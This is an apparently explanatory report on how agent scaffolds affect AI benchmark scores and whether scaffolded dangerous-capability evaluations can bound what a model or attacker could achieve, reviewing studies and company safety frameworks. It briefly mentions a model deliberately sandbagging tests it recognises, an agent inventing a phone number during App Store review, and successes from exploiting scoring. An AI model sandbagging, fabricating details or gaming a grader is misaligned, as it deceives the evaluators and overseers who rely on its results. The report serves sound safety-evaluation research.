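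To estimate the uncertainty, METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data, called bootstrap samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of them, so neither was clearly better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so it was probably somewhat worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One would expect this if training had absorbed the benefits of elaborate scaffolds. But METR's transcripts suggest another explanation, that the commercial scaffolds suit a different kind of work. In Codex, GPT-5 often finished by offering to make further changes, though there was no user to reply. In Claude Code, Opus 4.5 sometimes used most of its limited queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers. People normally check on these products while they work, but nobody did so in METR's tests.

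METR also ruled out the objection that Claude Code needs more tokens, since giving Opus 4.5 four times the token budget barely changed its time horizon.

METR had already found no major advantage for Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, so the comparison cannot show a trend. It also doesn't show that scaffolds had stopped mattering, because in preliminary measurements Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe.

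### A direct test of the prediction

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Starace pre-registered the study, publishing the predictions and planned analysis before collecting the data. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, with three attempts at each question.

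The first scaffold was ReAct. The second, Planner-Actor-Rater, uses separate model calls to divide up the task, carry out the parts and review progress. In the third, the model writes a plan without using tools, then carries it out in a fresh context. The table shows the difference between the best and worst scaffold for each model, excluding runs affected by a software defect.

| Model | Gap at Level 1 | Gap at Level 2 |
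|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

Starace predicted smaller gaps between scaffolds for the three strongest models, Opus, Gemini and GPT-5.5. The Claude models fit this prediction on the easier questions. On the harder ones, the strongest Claude model had the largest gap of any model, scoring 56% in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater. A statistical test confirmed that the effect of the scaffold differed between models, but not in the predicted direction.

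Christiano expected models to need less help on problems of a fixed difficulty while scaffolds kept their value on harder ones, and the Claude results resemble this. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern less well, since it gained little from the choice of scaffold at either level of difficulty.

The extra gain at Level 2 did not come from more computation. Averaged over the five models, ReAct made 22 tool calls and wrote about 4,800 tokens per attempt, while Planner-Actor-Rater made about nine calls and wrote 3,100 tokens. The more structured scaffolds also recovered from tool errors more often.

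Several features of the study make the 28-point gap hard to interpret. Starace had planned to let the models reason at length before answering, but turned this off to control costs. Models probably learn to plan and check their own work through training in written reasoning, so testing them with that reasoning turned off could make a scaffold that plans and checks look more useful than it would normally be. Gai and colleagues' experiment on competition mathematics had the same limitation.

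ReAct also had different tools from the two structured scaffolds. It used a web browser that the model had to operate page by page, while the structured scaffolds used a search tool and had a text editor. In the statistical model, the structured scaffolds had almost the same advantage over ReAct for Opus (1.20 and 1.29 logits), so the big difference is between scaffolds that also had different tools.

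The software defect came from an error code in Anthropic's service that stopped some runs. It mostly affected Claude models in the two structured scaffolds. If the stopped runs count as wrong answers, the gap for Opus at Level 2 falls from 28 points to 14. Counting them as wrong penalizes the structured scaffolds for the defect, but leaving them out may overstate those scaffolds' accuracy if harder questions were more likely to trigger the error. Half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and level were missing some runs, mainly because of this defect.

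Even with these flaws, the study is evidence against a general rule that better models need less scaffolding, because one of the strongest models available still showed a large gap, of 14 points.

Gundlach and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a broader dataset. They analysed 18 models on benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of each run. After they controlled for benchmark and cost, the choice of scaffold explained more of the remaining variation than the choice of model. This comparison somewhat understates the effect of model choice, because better models usually cost more, so controlling for cost removes part of the difference between them.

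The same analysis found that some scaffolds help every model and others help only some. On a set of scientific programming tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code made the models more accurate and cheaper to run than a general-purpose scaffold did. On GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to one designed for research helped some models and hurt others. Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to tell whether scaffolds are becoming more or less valuable.

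Very small models probably depend on scaffolds the most. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a scaffold for models that run on a laptop. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 0.821 out of 1 with this scaffold and 0.271 with the best of three rivals. In the rival scaffolds, the model usually stopped long before its time limit, which was at least 90 minutes. Of 54 runs, 53 ended within two minutes, and 31 of those scored zero.

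Mingbird checks the files a model produces and does not count a task as finished if the checks fail. In a separate experiment, turning off most of these checks lowered scores by 0.15, and putting the same instructions in the prompt did not make up for their absence. Wang and Huang argue that larger models supply this kind of control for themselves. That is plausible, but the tests used the builders' own tasks, and comparing small and large models gives better evidence about the effect of size than about what training can add to a model of a given size.

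### Training a model for one scaffold

Training can also make the choice of scaffold matter more. A model trained in one scaffold learns that scaffold's commands, output format and way of dividing up work, along with more general skills. If the general skills become tied to these details, the model may be able to use those skills only in that scaffold.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (Shibaev, Kudrevskaia et al., 2026) tested two SWE-agent-LM models with and without the SWE-agent scaffold. These are Qwen2.5-Coder models fine-tuned on transcripts of agents fixing software issues. The models had to write a missing piece of code in Django, the web framework that supplies 46% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Without the scaffold, the prompt contained the whole file. With it, the model received only the file's location and a description, and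 had ten steps to open the file, write the code and submit it.

| Model | Without scaffold | In SWE-agent, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

Training made both models much better in the scaffold, but neither became clearly better without it. The smaller one became almost useless without it, largely because it no longer gave plain answers. It wrapped its code in tags meant for an agent, and on 113 of the roughly 190 problems it had solved before training, its output could no longer run.

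The larger model kept its ability to answer plainly and gained 2.5 points, which could be chance. Fine-tuning had raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 7.0% to 40.2%, but it lost about three to seven points on two other kinds of Django task and a set of programming puzzles. The researchers ran seven models fine-tuned for SWE-bench on four other tests, and 18 of the 28 scores fell. Each score comes from a single run, so the small changes mean little individually, but the gains on SWE-bench clearly did not carry over to the other tests.

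The scaffold was also a poor way to do this task. Even with 75 steps instead of ten, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 63.5%, about the same as with the file in its prompt and no scaffold.

These results make the spread between scaffolds ambiguous. SWE-agent-LM-7B would show a very large spread between familiar and unfamiliar formats, even though its developers trained it in the skills that the scaffold needs. A developer who trained a model in many different scaffolds could narrow the spread even if the model remained unable to do the tasks without one.

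Commercial developers train models for their own products. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) reports that the model's training included tasks meant to make it a better collaborator in the Codex command-line tool. OpenAI recommended using the model only in Codex or similar environments.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also the first model OpenAI trained to manage its own context through compaction. When a long task nearly fills the context, the model reduces the history to its most important parts and continues in a fresh context. OpenAI reports that the model worked on some tasks for more than 24 hours this way. The scaffold normally controls what is kept between calls, so this is a fairly clear case of a developer training part of a scaffold into a model. Software outside the network still has to clear the old text and start the new context.

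OpenAI left compaction on in all its published tests, so they don't show how much the training contributed. It also used a higher reasoning setting for the new model than for the previous Codex model when it compared the two on SWE-bench Verified, where the score rose from 73.7% to 77.9%.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in several scaffolds. In METR's own scaffold, the model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes. In Codex it was less than an hour, and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction also seemed to do worse than METR's. METR called these findings preliminary because it could not run all the scaffolds on the same tasks and had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold. METR suspected that Codex suits different ways of working.

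So training for Codex had not made this model depend on Codex the way SWE-agent-LM-7B depended on its scaffold. Size may be one reason, since the 32-billion-parameter version of SWE-agent-LM also kept its ability to work without a scaffold. Another may be that OpenAI trained its model on a much wider range of work, including mathematics and research.

### How scaffolds change as models improve

Developers report that some parts of a scaffold lose their value and other parts replace them, a change that a single spread cannot show. In March 2026 an engineer at Anthropic gave a detailed example from a scaffold for building complete applications.

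An early version of the scaffold used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to finish its work too early as its context filled up. The scaffold periodically cleared the context and started a new agent with notes from the last one to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this problem, so the engineer dropped the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes them as "dead weight" on the newer model.

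With Opus 4.5, the scaffold still divided the work into "sprints" of one feature each. When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer removed the sprints as well, and the model worked coherently for more than two hours without them.

Two parts, a planner and an evaluator, remained useful. The planner expands a short request into a full specification, and without it the model built simpler applications. The evaluator uses the finished application as a person would and reports faults. In a music program built with Opus 4.6, for example, it found that the record button did not record anything. The engineer now ran the evaluator only at the end instead of after every sprint, and judged it unnecessary for tasks that Opus 4.6 could already do reliably. It still helped with tasks at the edge of the model's ability.

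Unlike the benchmark comparisons, this account follows specific components from one model to the next. But it relies on one engineer's judgment of a few applications, without repeated runs or scores. In one early comparison, the full scaffold also cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, so some of its advantage may have come from doing more work.

Better models also make new scaffolds possible. Anthropic says that its earlier models could not handle several execution environments at once, so it gave each agent only one. As the models improved, having a single environment became a limitation, and Anthropic designed a service in which an agent can send work to many environments and pass those environments to other agents. Similarly, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 learned to direct up to 100 subagents, and a scaffold of that size is worth building only if the model is good at delegating.

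Scaffolds normally put the full result of each search into the model's context. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that letting Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first raised its accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 45.3% to 61.6%. The gain depends on the model writing a good filter, so training that improves a model's coding could make this scaffold more valuable.

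The Anthropic engineer concluded that the range of useful scaffolds "doesn't shrink as models improve" but moves. If so, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds could stay about the same for years while training absorbed one design after another. Testing the same scaffold, such as the one with context resets, on successive models would show this absorption better than comparing the best scaffolds of each year.

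### Whether training was the cause

Even a clear fall in one scaffold's value would not show that training on agents' work caused it, because successive models differ in other ways too. For instance, Opus 4.6 was much better than its predecessor at finding information in long contexts, and that alone could make dividing the work into short sprints less useful. The improvement might have come from practice on long tasks, a change to the network, or both.

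Familiarity with a benchmark can also narrow the spread in scores between scaffolds. The issues in SWE-bench come from public projects, so a newer model may have seen some of the solutions during pretraining. A model that remembers the right change needs little help from any scaffold to find it, even if it has not learned to do anything that the scaffolds do.

Scaffolds also change over time, as people copy the designs that work and abandon those that don't. This would bring scores closer together even if the model stayed the same. The newest models in these comparisons also often had more reasoning time than the oldest, except in studies such as Starace's, which gave them no reasoning time.

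A developer could separate these causes by saving a copy of a model before training it on agent tasks, then training one copy in a scaffold and another outside it, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computation. Testing the original and both trained copies in the same set of scaffolds, and alone where the task allows, would show how much of any change came from the scaffolded training. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's account includes such an experiment.

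Shibaev and colleagues' test is closer to this design than any comparison between generations, because it uses the same underlying models before and after training. But it doesn't include the copy trained outside the scaffold, and the models are small by commercial standards. Training greatly improved how the models used their scaffold and added almost nothing to what they could do without it.

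## Whether scaffolded tests of dangerous capabilities set an upper bound

Developers who test a model for dangerous capabilities often set a threshold above which they will add safeguards or hold the model back. If the model scores below the threshold in a scaffold, they would like to conclude that its capabilities are below the threshold too. That follows only if nobody else can get a higher score from the same model or a later version of it.

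### Four possible bounds

A model M scores R(M) working alone and R(M, S) in the testers' scaffold, S. Let S* be any other scaffold someone might build, and M′ be M after further training. The tested score R(M, S) could be an upper bound on four different things.

| What the test might bound | Inequality | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without a scaffold | R(M) ≤ R(M, S) | The scaffold does not get in the model's way |
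| The same model in another scaffold | R(M, S*) ≤ R(M, S) | Nobody finds a better scaffold |
| The model after further training, without a scaffold | R(M′) ≤ R(M, S) | Training adds no more than the scaffold did |
| The trained model in the scaffold again | R(M′, S) ≤ R(M, S) | Training adds nothing beyond what the scaffold already supplied |

A model's score on a scaffolded test is usually an upper bound on how well it would do alone, but not always. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved about half of a set of Django tasks by itself and none of them in a scaffold with a ten-step limit. Testers can avoid this problem by running the model both ways and reporting the higher score.

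If the scaffold does not hinder the trained model, so that R(M′) ≤ R(M′, S), then one of the two inequalities about training implies the other: a trained model that beats the old scaffolded score alone also beats it in the scaffold. The reverse does not follow, because a trained model can fall short of the old score alone but beat it in the scaffold.

A bound on the trained model in its scaffold would be the most useful of the four bounds for safety, because an attacker can use training and scaffolds together. It is also the hardest to justify, because training that improves a model usually improves any system built on it. In AlphaGo Zero, for example, the search improved along with the network.

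### One scaffold is not a ceiling

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCreate*, compared five leading open-source scaffolds on the same 300 software issues from SWE-bench Lite, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, or 49%. Together, the five scaffolds solved 184, or 61%, so the best one missed 37 issues that GPT-4o solved with another scaffold. The other four each missed between 65 and 82 of the 184. Only 52 issues were solved by all five.

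Some of this difference is probably luck. A model that samples its answers will solve somewhat different issues on each run even in one scaffold, and Hao and colleagues do not compare the five scaffolds with five runs of the best one. Luck matters for judging scaffold design, but less for safety, since an attacker can also try again. A better objection is that the attacker has to know which of the five attempts succeeded. SWE-bench uses hidden tests to determine this. An attacker would need another way to tell, though for many attacks the result itself would show whether the attempt worked.

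A scaffold can lower a model's score for trivial reasons. Hao and colleagues noticed that agents often committed their changes before submitting them, which left the evaluation with an empty patch. Adding one check before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. The model had already done the work in those cases, but a tester who looked only at the score would have concluded that it could not do it.

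Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) report a much wider gap in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a deliberately simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 62.2% for the best public scaffold known to use the same model. The best scaffolds typically allow more computation or more tools, and often include prompts written for the benchmark, such as separate instructions for isolating a bug and writing test cases. Part of the gap therefore comes from tailoring the scaffold to one test, but an attacker with one target could also tailor a scaffold to it.

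They forecast scores for January 2026 under weak and strong elicitation (the work of getting a model to show its full ability). The forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. They thought the gap on Cybench was smaller because far fewer people had tried to raise scores on it. A small gap between known scaffolds can therefore mean that the model is near its limit or that hardly anyone has looked for a better scaffold.

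The 54% forecast for weak elicitation was far too low. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before January 2026, scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold about as simple as the one Pimpale and colleagues used. They had warned that their method left out the growing use of test-time compute and might be too conservative. A developer who had treated their forecast as a ceiling on the next year's models in simple scaffolds would have been wrong by more than 20 points.

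The largest jump from a new scaffold was in a dangerous capability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo at first succeeded on only 5% of one group of tasks in CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark. A new scaffold, Project Naptime, raised the same model's success rate to 71% with a single attempt and 100% with several.

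Better-known scaffolds do not always produce such gains. METR, for instance, found that Claude Code and Codex did not clearly beat its own scaffolds. If testers try several good designs and none improves the results, that is some evidence that the results are close to the most the model can do, but only with designs similar to the ones they tried.

### The case for a bound on later training

Distillation provides the best argument that later versions of a model won't exceed its scaffolded score. When Gai and colleagues trained student models once to imitate a scaffolded system of the same size, the students mostly scored below it, and some didn't improve at all. The theory of fixed-depth networks and the Go results also support this argument.

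This bound is useful when a developer distills a scaffolded system into a model of the same size to make a fast product that will run without tools or repeated calls. If the scaffolded system is safely below a threshold, the product probably is too.

However, developers and attackers can easily violate these conditions. A larger student can outperform the scaffolded system, and a student that writes a longer chain of thought can carry out the scaffold's steps itself.

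Training on outcomes removes the limit more directly, because it rewards any method that works rather than imitation of the scaffold's method. Training Qwen3-8B this way on chemical reactions, without a scaffold, raised its score above the original model's score with one.

A trained model can go back into a scaffold. After training on its own debates, Llama-8B answering alone beat the original debating system, and it did better still when it debated copies of itself.

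### An example with a threshold at 50%

Suppose a developer uses a set of tasks as a proxy for a dangerous capability, and will add stronger safeguards if a model solves 50% of them. The model solves 20% alone and 40% in the developer's scaffold, so the developer doesn't add the safeguards. The developer then trains one copy of the model to imitate the scaffold, and that copy absorbs 40% of the scaffold's gain, about the same share as in Gai and colleagues' mathematics experiment. It trains a second copy on similar tasks, with a reward for correct results.

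| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model, alone | 20% |
| Original model, in the scaffold | 40% |
| Copy trained to imitate the scaffold, alone | 28% |
| The same copy, in the scaffold | 39–51% |
| Copy trained on outcomes, alone | 45% |
| The same copy, in the scaffold | 57–69% |

The ranges depend on how much the scaffold still helps after training. The scaffold originally raised the odds of success from 0.25 (20 successes for every 80 failures) to 0.67, which is a factor of 2.67. The higher figure in each range assumes the same factor. The lower figure assumes the scaffold lost half its effect on the logit scale, which leaves a factor of 1.63.

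The 40% ceiling holds for the imitating copy when it works alone, but that copy might just cross the threshold when it is put back in the scaffold. The copy trained on outcomes scores 45% alone, so it would look safe if the developer retested it without the scaffold. With the scaffold, it would reach 50% even if the scaffold kept only about a fifth of its original effect.

The original model is also close to the threshold. A better scaffold would have to multiply its odds by 1.5 to raise it from 40% to 50%. In Pimpale and colleagues' comparison, moving from the simple scaffold to the best public one multiplied Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds by 3.3.

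### Lower bounds and stated attackers

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish only lower bounds on a model's capabilities. A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a failure might be due to the model, the prompt, the scaffold or the lack of some further training. Testers have no principled way to tell whether they have found the best combination. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a dangerous task may also learn what it lacks from material a user puts in its context, so it might still complete the whole task.

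Starace notes that METR, in its original paper on time horizons, likewise accepts that proper elicitation can make a very large difference and presents its figures as reasonable lower bounds. METR had spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR now tries to limit the problem. Its staff choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures on a small development set, then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set. They check whether the model had enough tokens and whether any apparent successes came from exploiting the scoring. Even so, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test can't show how much more the model could do, so a high score can also be a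 lower bound.

It may be enough for a developer to show that a particular model is unlikely to give a stated kind of attacker a dangerous capability before the next test, without bounding everything the model could ever do. This requires strong elicitation and test results that fall below the danger threshold by some margin. Three conditions make such a claim plausible.

A scaffolded test can set an upper bound only if the model stays fixed. If the developer keeps the weights secure and limits what customers can train, attackers can change the scaffold but not the model. The bound also has to cover a limited period, so that testers need to anticipate only the scaffolds people might build within some months. And the developer has to specify the attacker's skill, money and number of attempts. If a model succeeds on 10% of attempts and the attacker can recognise a success, seven independent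 attempts give a 52% chance of at least one. A test that allows one attempt is therefore weak evidence of what an attacker who can make seven could achieve.

Barnett and Thiergart partly accept this approach for misuse, saying that evaluations could in principle assess it if testers are better than attackers at bringing out dangerous capabilities. Testers can have advantages, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to fine-tune it on the capability being tested. They can then run the fine-tuned model in a scaffold instead of guessing its score. But these advantages last only while the weights are secure, and testers who can outdo amateurs may not match a state. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought it extremely likely that existing tests missed important threats or failed to bring out models' full abilities.

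They also thought elicitation might get easier as developers trained models for agentic work, because such models might rely less on scaffolds. That has happened on SWE-bench Verified, where simple scaffolds have caught up with elaborate ones, but not on Terminal-Bench or the harder GAIA questions.

The approach works much less well if the danger comes from the model itself. A model pursuing its own aims is not limited to methods that human testers thought of. It might also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test that it recognises. Fine-tuning can counter sandbagging when people have examples of the skill to train on, but they would have none for a superhuman skill, such as finding kinds of software flaw that no human has found. Neither better scaffolds nor a margin based on past gains from scaffolds would solve this problem.

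### Tests that look for the upper limit

Most benchmarks measure average performance on many short tasks, which can hide what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a complementary kind of test, in which an agent works on one long, realistic task, often with real websites or customers. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the skill under test, such as a CAPTCHA or a server failure, and researchers read the logs closely instead of relying on a score.

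Cost is one reason benchmarks can understate ability. Anthropic's experiment in which Claude agents wrote a C compiler cost about $20,000, which is too expensive to repeat for hundreds of tasks. But one well-supported success is enough to show that something is possible, without the large sample needed to measure an average.

In their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to sign the app, publish a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through review. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials. The logs showed that it had also invented a phone number for the review. The experiment cost about $1,000, of which $25 was for development and the rest was for repeatedly checking the review status.

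Kapoor and colleagues describe the aim of such tests as finding the upper bound of what agents can achieve, though not in the sense of a guaranteed maximum. The App Store result shows that the agent can do the task, which raises the lower bound on its ability, but a larger budget or a better scaffold might have achieved more. This is still a big improvement for a safety test, because the new lower bound is closer to what a determined user could do.

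The method has drawbacks. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent did, and a handful of runs can't reliably rank models. Testers also can't infer much about the success rate from one success, so Kapoor and colleagues recommend reporting successes per dollar, or the chance of success over many attempts, where testers can afford to measure them. Those figures would also make it easier to compare the test with an attacker's likely budget.

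### How large a margin should be

One early way to set a margin was to express each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed published improvements from tools, prompting methods, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and generated training data. For each, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount. If a scaffold raises a score from 40% to 50%, and training with five times the compute would do the same, the scaffold's compute-equivalent gain is five.

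Most of the enhancements in the review were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some more than a twentyfold increase. They were also cheap, as fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in September 2023. It called for a buffer large enough that a model would stay below a dangerous level even if its effective training compute, which also counts improvements in method, grew sixfold. Davidson and colleagues' estimates, which use a related measure, suggest that a single ordinary enhancement could use up most of that buffer. Two independent enhancements, each equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute, would together be equivalent to a 25-fold increase, but in practice gains often overlap. For example, retries and majority votes both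 correct careless mistakes.

The measure also has a conceptual problem, because a scaffold's compute-equivalent gain has no finite value for a task that depends on information available only at run time.

In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer, and that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as sampling several answers or prompting for a chain of thought. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be low.

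A margin can also be based directly on past gains from better scaffolds. For three of the results above, the next table shows the highest score a model could get in a test and still be below 50% after a similar improvement. The calculation assumes that the improvement multiplies the odds of success by the same factor as before.

| Improvement with the same model | Before | After | Highest score that leaves enough room |
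|---|---|---|---|
| Best of five scaffolds to any of the five, GPT-4o | 49% | 61% | 38% |
| Simple scaffold to best public one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33% | 62% | 23% |
| Early cybersecurity test to Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo | 5% | 71% | 2% |

The limits vary widely because they depend on the quality of the first test. A developer who has already tried several strong scaffolds might defend a limit of 38%, but one who tested a cybersecurity model in a crude scaffold would need a limit near 2%, so low that almost no useful model could pass. Strong elicitation is therefore usually a better choice than a huge margin. None of these limits allows for further training, and three cases are a poor basis for a general rule.

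Uncertainty makes large margins necessary. The *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), calls for quantitative methods of risk assessment partly to reduce that need.

The margin also has to last until the next test. Barnett and Thiergart describe how developers hope to detect weaker "precursor" abilities before dangerous ones appear, and how this can fail. Suppose a developer tests every six months and finds nothing in January. If a precursor appears in February and the dangerous ability in June, the July test comes too late. A better scaffold or other elicitation method could also raise both abilities at once and leave no warning period.

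### What company frameworks and the EU code require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a record of how its rules changed. They became less numerical over time.

| Version | Elicitation | Margin | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold buffer | Every three months |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Match the expected effort of adversaries | Informal estimates of further progress | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of enhancements |
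| 3.4, July 2026 | No specific rule | No number | Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra updates for some models |

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, early versions of the RSP committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. A test that wrongly placed a model below that level could therefore have removed the reason for a pause. Version 2.2 still let Anthropic deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it did not specify how far.

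Version 3.4 relies on published arguments about risk instead. Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It also promises one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, such as automating AI research. A better scaffold for an existing model does not clearly trigger either promise, so Anthropic might not analyse its effects until the next regular report, up to six months later.

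OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities, according to AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. The framework combines tests that OpenAI can run often with rarer and more thorough "deep dives". Frequent tests are needed because OpenAI can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI also commits to reassessing safeguards when new evidence emerges, which would presumably include a new scaffold that raised a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities.

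OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests and expert assessments of its upcoming model Astra, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI acted on this result in August 2026 without waiting for the model to demonstrate the capability, which is a sensible way to use tests that give only lower bounds. Models closer to a threshold will trigger this response more often. In February 2026 Anthropic said that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds, for automating AI research, was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like.

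Barnett and Thiergart note that Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework also relied explicitly on a safety buffer. The framework was at version 3.0 by September 2025, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a more explicit standard for elicitation. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their elicitation effort must match what potential attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model. Example measures include scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and more computation during the test. A template for company frameworks that METR (2025) drew from the code adds set times for lighter and fuller tests during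 development and deployment, along with "appropriate safety margins".

The word "appropriate" doesn't specify how big the margin must be. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) judged 12 company frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, an outsider cannot tell whether a margin is big enough. The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual tests could be better or worse. Some of the frameworks have also changed since.

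Stelling and colleagues also note that better scaffolds can make new safeguards necessary even when the model stays the same. A developer should therefore retest when scaffolds improve, as well as after training. One simple approach would be to rerun its dangerous-capability tests with a new scaffold within weeks of a public or internal result showing that the scaffold substantially raises an existing model's score on a related benchmark.

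### Models with downloadable weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can train the model further, remove its safety training or build a new scaffold around it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that attackers are then on essentially the same footing as evaluators, and the same is true if someone steals the weights of a closed model.

Further training can greatly change a model's test results. For example, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on agents' transcripts raised its SWE-bench Verified score nearly sixfold. A test of the original model would have missed most of the capability that people could get by training its public weights. The same could happen with a dangerous skill if someone had suitable training data.

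Retesting is also less useful for open models, because a developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. If a new scaffold pushes a closed model over a threshold, its developer can restrict access that day. The developer of an open model can only warn defenders and apply the finding to future releases. An open model's margin therefore has to cover all the years people may use it, not just the months until the next test.

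Over those years, stronger models will become available as teachers, and their demonstrations can teach the original model abilities it would have been unlikely to find by itself. Davidson and colleagues warned in 2023 that enhancements would be hard to govern because a wide range of people would be able to make them.

Before release, a developer can fine-tune the model on the capability of concern, test it in several strong scaffolds and measure how far the score rises. This gives a much better estimate than testing the model as released, but it is still a lower bound on what others might achieve with more money, better data or later methods. The network's size and depth limit what it can compute in a single pass, but long chains of thought and repeated calls loosen those limits too much for them to serve as a safety margin.
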